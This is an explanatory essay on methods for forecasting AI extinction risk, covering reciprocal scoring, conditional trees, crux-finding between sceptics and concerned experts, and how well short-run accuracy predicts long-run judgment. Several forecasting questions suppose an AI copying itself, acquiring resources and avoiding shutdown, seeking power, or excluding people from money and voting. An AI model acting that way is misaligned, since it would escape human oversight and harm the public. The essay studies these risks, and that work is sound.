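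The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Extinction included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's forecasts despite months of argument. They suggest that people look for evidence confirming their views when embarrassing feedback becomes less likely. If so, this casts some doubt on the 2022 plan, because reciprocal scoring was supposed to hold forecasters accountable in the absence of such feedback.

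There are also more mundane explanations. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, former participants recalled hastily written notes, waits of more than a week for a reply, and mostly anonymous teammates. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

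The Unjournal published two evaluations of FRI's working paper, *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024) and *Evaluation 2*. At its request, the AI model Claude later compared the reviewers' criticisms with the published article. Claude's unverified summary, *Deep Analysis*, lists concerns about dropouts, the choice of experts, the lack of training, confidence intervals that did not capture the uncertainty properly, and missing statistical inference. According to Claude, the journal version did not add the statistical tests. The reviewers also asked whether seeing earlier forecasts had anchored participants' answers. Anchoring matters most for reciprocal scoring, since an earlier forecast gives everyone a shared starting point. The Unjournal cautioned that Claude or the reviewers might be mistaken.

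FRI's survey of the public gives another reason to distrust estimates of small probabilities. When FRI asked 912 college graduates for percentages, their median for human extinction by 2100 was 5%, close to the XPT experts' 6%. FRI then questioned people from the same sample again, this time giving examples of very unlikely events and asking for odds. The new estimates were about a million times lower. Because the follow-up changed both the format and the examples, it is unclear which caused the drop.

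Reciprocal scoring would not catch an error caused by the answer format. If percentages push everyone's answers up, two teams answering in percentages will both be too high, and each will still predict the other's answers well. If both teams switched to odds, they might agree just as closely on a very different number.

### Why did the best predictors of others see less risk?

Among both superforecasters and experts, participants with high intersubjective accuracy tended to give lower estimates of the risk of extinction and catastrophe from every source. A catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table compares the median estimate of all participants with that of the fifth who were best at predicting others' forecasts.

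| Group | People | AI extinction by 2100 | AI catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 88 | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters | 16 | 0.088% | 1.82% |
| All AI experts | 29–30 | 3% | 12% |
| Top fifth of AI experts | 5 | 0.24% | 3% |

One interpretation is that predicting other people takes good judgment, which also improves forecasts about AI. A person has to understand arguments she rejects and estimate how much weight others will give them. Hadshar considers it plausible that this skill carries over to forecasting AI, in which case the lower estimates deserve more weight. Karger and colleagues' 2025 finding that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts also fits this interpretation.

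But another explanation fits that finding equally well. People often assume that others think as they do, which leads to larger errors for those whose views are further from the group's. Suppose one forecaster believes the risk of extinction is 10%, another believes it is 0.01%, and both assume that superforecasters agree with them. The first misses the superforecasters' median by 9.62 percentage points and the second by only 0.37. The second looks like a much better judge of people, though she made the same mistake and may know no more about people or AI.

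Hadshar's breakdown of the scores gives some support to each side. The superforecasters' lead came from predicting other superforecasters. She points out that they are a small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Their lead may therefore reflect familiarity with each other's views, which is not evidence about extinction. But they also predicted the experts about as well as the experts did. If people were only projecting their own views, the experts should have had an advantage there.

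Projection also doesn't easily explain why the top fifth fell below both groups' medians. Someone who assumed that everyone shared her view of AI extinction would have predicted the two groups best if she put the risk between their medians of 0.38% and 3%. The most likely reason is that participants predicted others' forecasts on many questions. Most of the other extinction medians were tiny, such as the superforecasters' 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.0043% for natural causes, and people who gave low estimates for one risk tended to give low estimates for the rest. People who habitually gave low estimates could therefore have scored well overall without any special insight into AI.

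Checking whether the people who predicted others well were also right about the world would help decide between these explanations. FRI now has the outcomes of 38 XPT questions, but its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* does not compare accuracy on them with skill at predicting others. It does compare accuracy with views about long-run risk, and finds no significant correlation. This is a mild warning, because if intersubjective accuracy were a close substitute for real accuracy, the most accurate forecasters should also have given lower risks.

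Some forecasters with strong records elsewhere are more worried about AI than the typical superforecaster. A reader of FRI's announcement noticed that the forecasting group Samotsvety and the platform Metaculus, which had both done very well in Scott Alexander's annual contests, gave higher estimates of AI risk. The reader admitted that the sample was small and that they might have been looking for this pattern.

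Nobody appears to have published a replication of the 2021 experiment in 2025 or 2026, either with the original design or with a reference panel whose forecasts are never scored against outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, still describes extending track-record methods to long-horizon questions as an open problem.

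## Can questions that resolve within a few years stand in for distant ones?

Two teams can predict each other's forecasts closely and still share a mistake about 2100. The 2022 plan therefore also relies on near-term proxies, questions that resolve within a few years and seem to bear on the distant outcome. The answer to such a question might make extinction look more or less likely, or it might show which forecasters understand AI and so whose estimates for 2100 to trust. The evidence so far is fairly discouraging for both uses.

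### How a conditional tree works

A conditional tree branches according to whether certain near-term events happen, and Karger and colleagues judge each event by its evidence ratio. If X is the distant outcome and A is the earlier event, a panel of forecasters estimates the probability of X with and without A, and the ratio is

|mean P(X if A) − mean P(X if not A)| / (ε + average spread)

The average spread is the mean of two standard deviations, one for each branch, which measure how much the forecasters disagree. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. An event scores well if it moves the panel's average estimate a long way and forecasters largely agree about the risk once they know whether it happened.

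The 2022 report illustrates this with two invented trees for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2070. The first question in one tree is whether AI will score above 70% by 2030 on APPS, a collection of programming problems. In the other, it is whether the Boston Red Sox will win the 2030 World Series. The next question in both is whether annual global economic growth will exceed 15% by 2045. The last column below shows the total risk for each opening branch, calculated from the report's figures.

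| Opening branch | Chance of 15% growth | Risk with that growth | Risk without it | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes the programming test | 45% | 20% | 8% | 13.4% |
| AI fails it | 10% | 5% | 1% | 1.4% |
| Red Sox win | 15% | 15% | 8% | 9.05% |
| Red Sox do not win | 15% | 15% | 8% | 9.05% |

The result of the programming test moves the risk by 12 percentage points. The report gives no spreads, so calculating the ratio requires an assumption. If forecasters' estimates had a standard deviation of 6 points where AI passes and 2 points where it fails, the average would be 4 and the programming question would score 12 / 4 = 3. If they disagreed twice as much, it would score 1.5. The baseball question scores 0 whatever the spread, because its result does not move the risk.

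The ratio ignores how likely the event is, which is a serious gap. Karger and colleagues point out that a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the danger of nuclear extinction but is extremely improbable, while naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are much likelier but would barely change it. They advise teams to look for events between these extremes, but their formula could still rank the attack on Tokyo far above any event a forecaster might expect to see. The ratio is also higher when forecasters agree, so a panel whose members all rely on the same source could produce a high one.

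### Asking experts what would change their minds

FRI tried conditional trees on AI between May 2022 and October 2023. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes hour-long interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named plausible events that would shift the estimate, usually one for each of three successive dates. Staff turned the answers into 75 questions with precise resolution criteria. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the risk above 10% and only one put it below 1%, so they were not a cross-section of their field.

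To rate the questions, the study used value of information, which does take account of how likely an event is. It measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate, weighting each possible answer by its probability. If the estimate moves from p to q, the size of the change is

q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

McCaslin and colleagues express the result as a percentage of what the forecaster would gain from knowing for certain whether AI will cause extinction. For example, one superforecaster saw only a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be keeping large numbers of people from their money, the polls or the internet, but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The question scored 25%, a huge value for this study.

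Eight superforecasters, who all put the risk of extinction at 1% or less, gave one-minute answers to help cut the 75 questions to a short list. They then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven concerned experts answered random selections from the list. The table gives average scores for some of the questions.

| Question | Year | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the world's response fails to reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
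| AI systems exclude many people from money, voting, travel or the internet | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system that has sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be cheap and feasible | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI investment is high but safety is poor | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
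| No AI is both generally capable and demonstrably aligned with human aims | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

These rankings are fragile. The forecaster who scored the exclusion question at 25% accounts for most of its 3.55% average, and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. One strong opinion also moved the question about a million deaths up the rankings. No difference between any two questions in the main survey was statistically significant.

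The pattern in the experts' column is more robust, and it is a problem for the 2022 plan because the more informative questions resolve too late to serve as near-term proxies. The experts' questions about 2050 to 2070 averaged 5.9%, compared with 0.63% for questions about 2030, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.043). These experts most wanted to know whether anyone would succeed in aligning advanced AI, and they did not expect to learn much about that by 2030.

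Seven superforecasters also estimated the risk under every combination of answers to four leading questions. Their average estimate was 0.94%, which would rise to about 10% if all four events happened and fall to about 0.3% if none did. Even 10% is lower than the average expert estimate in the study, which was 16.8%.

Interviews seemed to produce better questions than forecasting websites do. FRI compared the questions from its interviews with ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold, where the public can forecast. Among questions resolving by 2030, the superforecasters found those from the interviews nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving later, they found them eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

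I would not read much into the exact multiple.

The same superforecasters had helped choose which interview questions to keep, while the platform questions were chosen for their popularity. Without the single score of 25%, the factor of nine would fall to about six. That is still a real advantage, but the platform questions are a weak standard, since the most informative one scored 0.28%.

### Sceptics and concerned experts look for a crux

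FRI also asked people who disagreed about AI to search for decisive questions together. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. The participants debated online and in moderated calls for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

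Participants estimated the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, which included extinction and a collapse lasting a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The debate explained little of this modest convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the policy response to AI risk, which had grown after OpenAI released GPT-4.

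Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's estimates. The best crux for bringing the sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance but would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%, if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance and would become slightly less worried if it did not happen. FRI expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

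Part of the reason is arithmetic, since someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot coherently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute also suggests that if one question could settle much of a large dispute, the two sides would already disagree less, but an example in the full report shows that this is not quite right. Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so learning the answer would settle nearly all of their dispute. The real participants did not disagree in this way.

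Many familiar topics made poor cruxes. Faster American economic growth by 2030 had no value of information for the median person in either group. If AI solved novel mathematical problems, the median sceptic would put the risk at 0.12%, compared with 0.10% otherwise, and the median concerned participant would be slightly less worried.

The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds about AI risk. For the concerned group, the best question resolving by 2030 was whether respected alignment researchers would change theirs. Proxies of this kind are another intersubjective measure and give no independent check on what the group believes, although people can reasonably learn from trusted peers, who may have noticed something new.

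Misunderstanding seems unlikely to be the main cause of the rest of the disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%. They differed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over a thousand years, however, their estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI, including large falls in population or well-being, were not far apart, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

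Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the two groups differed in outlook. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, while concerned participants started from the many species that died out after humans arrived. Questions about 2030 are unlikely to show which starting point is better.

Most of the cruxes resolve in 2030, and FRI does not appear to have published a list of those that have resolved early or a follow-up survey of the participants. The conditional-trees study provides a little evidence of forecasters updating. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, two of seven superforecasters raised their estimates of the probability of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues could not say whether events or the exercise of thinking through scenarios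 had persuaded them.

### Does short-run accuracy show whom to trust?

The outcome of a question could reveal a poor forecaster even if it provides little evidence about extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared the outcomes with participants' 2022 forecasts. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants outperformed the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations.

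Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
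| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These results separate the groups far better than human survival to 2100 could, since survival would give a likelihood ratio of only about 1.03. The Olympiad result alone favors the experts by a ratio of 8.6 / 2.3, or about 3.7. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65, but that is valid only if the outcomes were independent, and rapid progress in language models probably drove all of them.

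The experts' advantage may also reflect a general tendency to expect fast technological change. In climate technology, that tendency made them less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million.

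If the missed forecasts about AI mean only that powerful AI is more likely to arrive this century, they should change anyone's view of extinction very little. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already thought its arrival 90% likely. Raising that to certainty, with nothing else changed, would move their estimate of catastrophe from 0.12% to 0.13%.

Timing could matter much more. The sceptics spread their 30% chance of severe harm over a thousand years and did not expect AI to displace humans until about 2450. If they have underestimated the pace of AI generally, more of that risk falls before 2100, and society has less time to prepare. Much of the 30% concerns outcomes short of extinction, so it would be wrong to move the whole figure forward. Still, a superforecaster who gave AI a 2% chance of Olympiad gold has good reason to revisit an extinction estimate that depends on slow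 progress. The missed forecasts are much weaker evidence about whether an advanced AI would want to kill everyone or be able to.

XPT participants' short-run accuracy did not correlate with their beliefs about long-run risk, but this is weak evidence that accuracy is irrelevant. Many of the 38 short-run questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. A test on which that rule does so well cannot identify who would recognise a sudden break with the past, the skill that matters most for judging extinction risk.

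More XPT questions resolve in 2030. In one, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. FRI also began a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in November 2025 to collect repeated expert predictions of AI progress. Repeated predictions, unlike a single tournament, could show whether people revise their distant forecasts when nearer ones fail, but they would not by themselves provide a way to score the distant forecasts.

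### How far ahead is a forecast useful?

Karger and colleagues offer a simple model of the trade-off between near and distant questions. A forecast's usefulness is its accuracy multiplied by its timeliness, where timeliness reflects how much warning it gives. For a forecast t years ahead,

accuracy = short-term accuracy × d^√t

timeliness = log √(1 + t) + 0.1

The constant d sets how slowly accuracy decays. The authors assume 0.75 for ordinary scoring and 0.9, a slower decay, for reciprocal scoring. With base-10 logarithms, which keep timeliness between 0 and 1 over 50 years, usefulness peaks at about 6 years for ordinary scoring and 24 years for reciprocal scoring, within the ranges of 5 to 10 and 20 to 40 years that they report.

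Both constants are guesses, and the choice makes a large difference. After 50 years, a forecast would keep 13% of its short-term accuracy if d is 0.75 and 47% if d is 0.9.

Tetlock and Karger conclude that policy-makers should give most weight to one-to-three-year forecasts from good conditional trees, followed by reciprocally scored forecasts for four to ten years, and should be wary of anything much longer. The formula alone does not support this conclusion, since with d at 0.9 a one-year forecast is less than half as useful as a 24-year one. The conclusion depends more on economic simulations by Millner and Heyen, in which policy-makers could replace long-run forecasts with a series of short-run ones at acceptable cost, provided they could keep adjusting their decisions. Relying on short-run forecasts seems sensible for dangers that build gradually, but it is less reassuring if a safeguard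 takes fifteen years to put in place or a catastrophe leaves no time to adjust.

Tetlock and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence about how accuracy decays, using decades-old forecasts of slow-moving variables in world politics. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, experts beat simple extrapolation from base rates over 25 years on at least some types of question, but were much less accurate than they were over two years or less. This counts against the view that long-range forecasting is hopeless. It does not settle the value of d for AI, where the variables in the XPT's benchmark questions changed quickly, and it does not test whether reciprocal scoring slows the decay.

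The 2022 report also draws on the surrogate index, a method that Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang set out in 2019. Suppose researchers want to know how a childhood programme will affect earnings in adulthood. They take earlier cases in which both the short-run results and the later earnings are known, estimate how the results predict the earnings, and apply that relationship to the children in the new programme. The estimate can be good if the short-run measures capture the programme's long-run effects and the old relationship still holds.

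Researchers have no earlier cases of extinction caused by AI, so they can't calculate how often it follows an event such as an AI system passing a programming test. A conditional tree relies instead on forecasters' estimates of the risk on each branch. When a near-term question resolves, researchers learn which branch the world has taken, but the risk assigned to that branch is still a judgment that nobody has been able to score.
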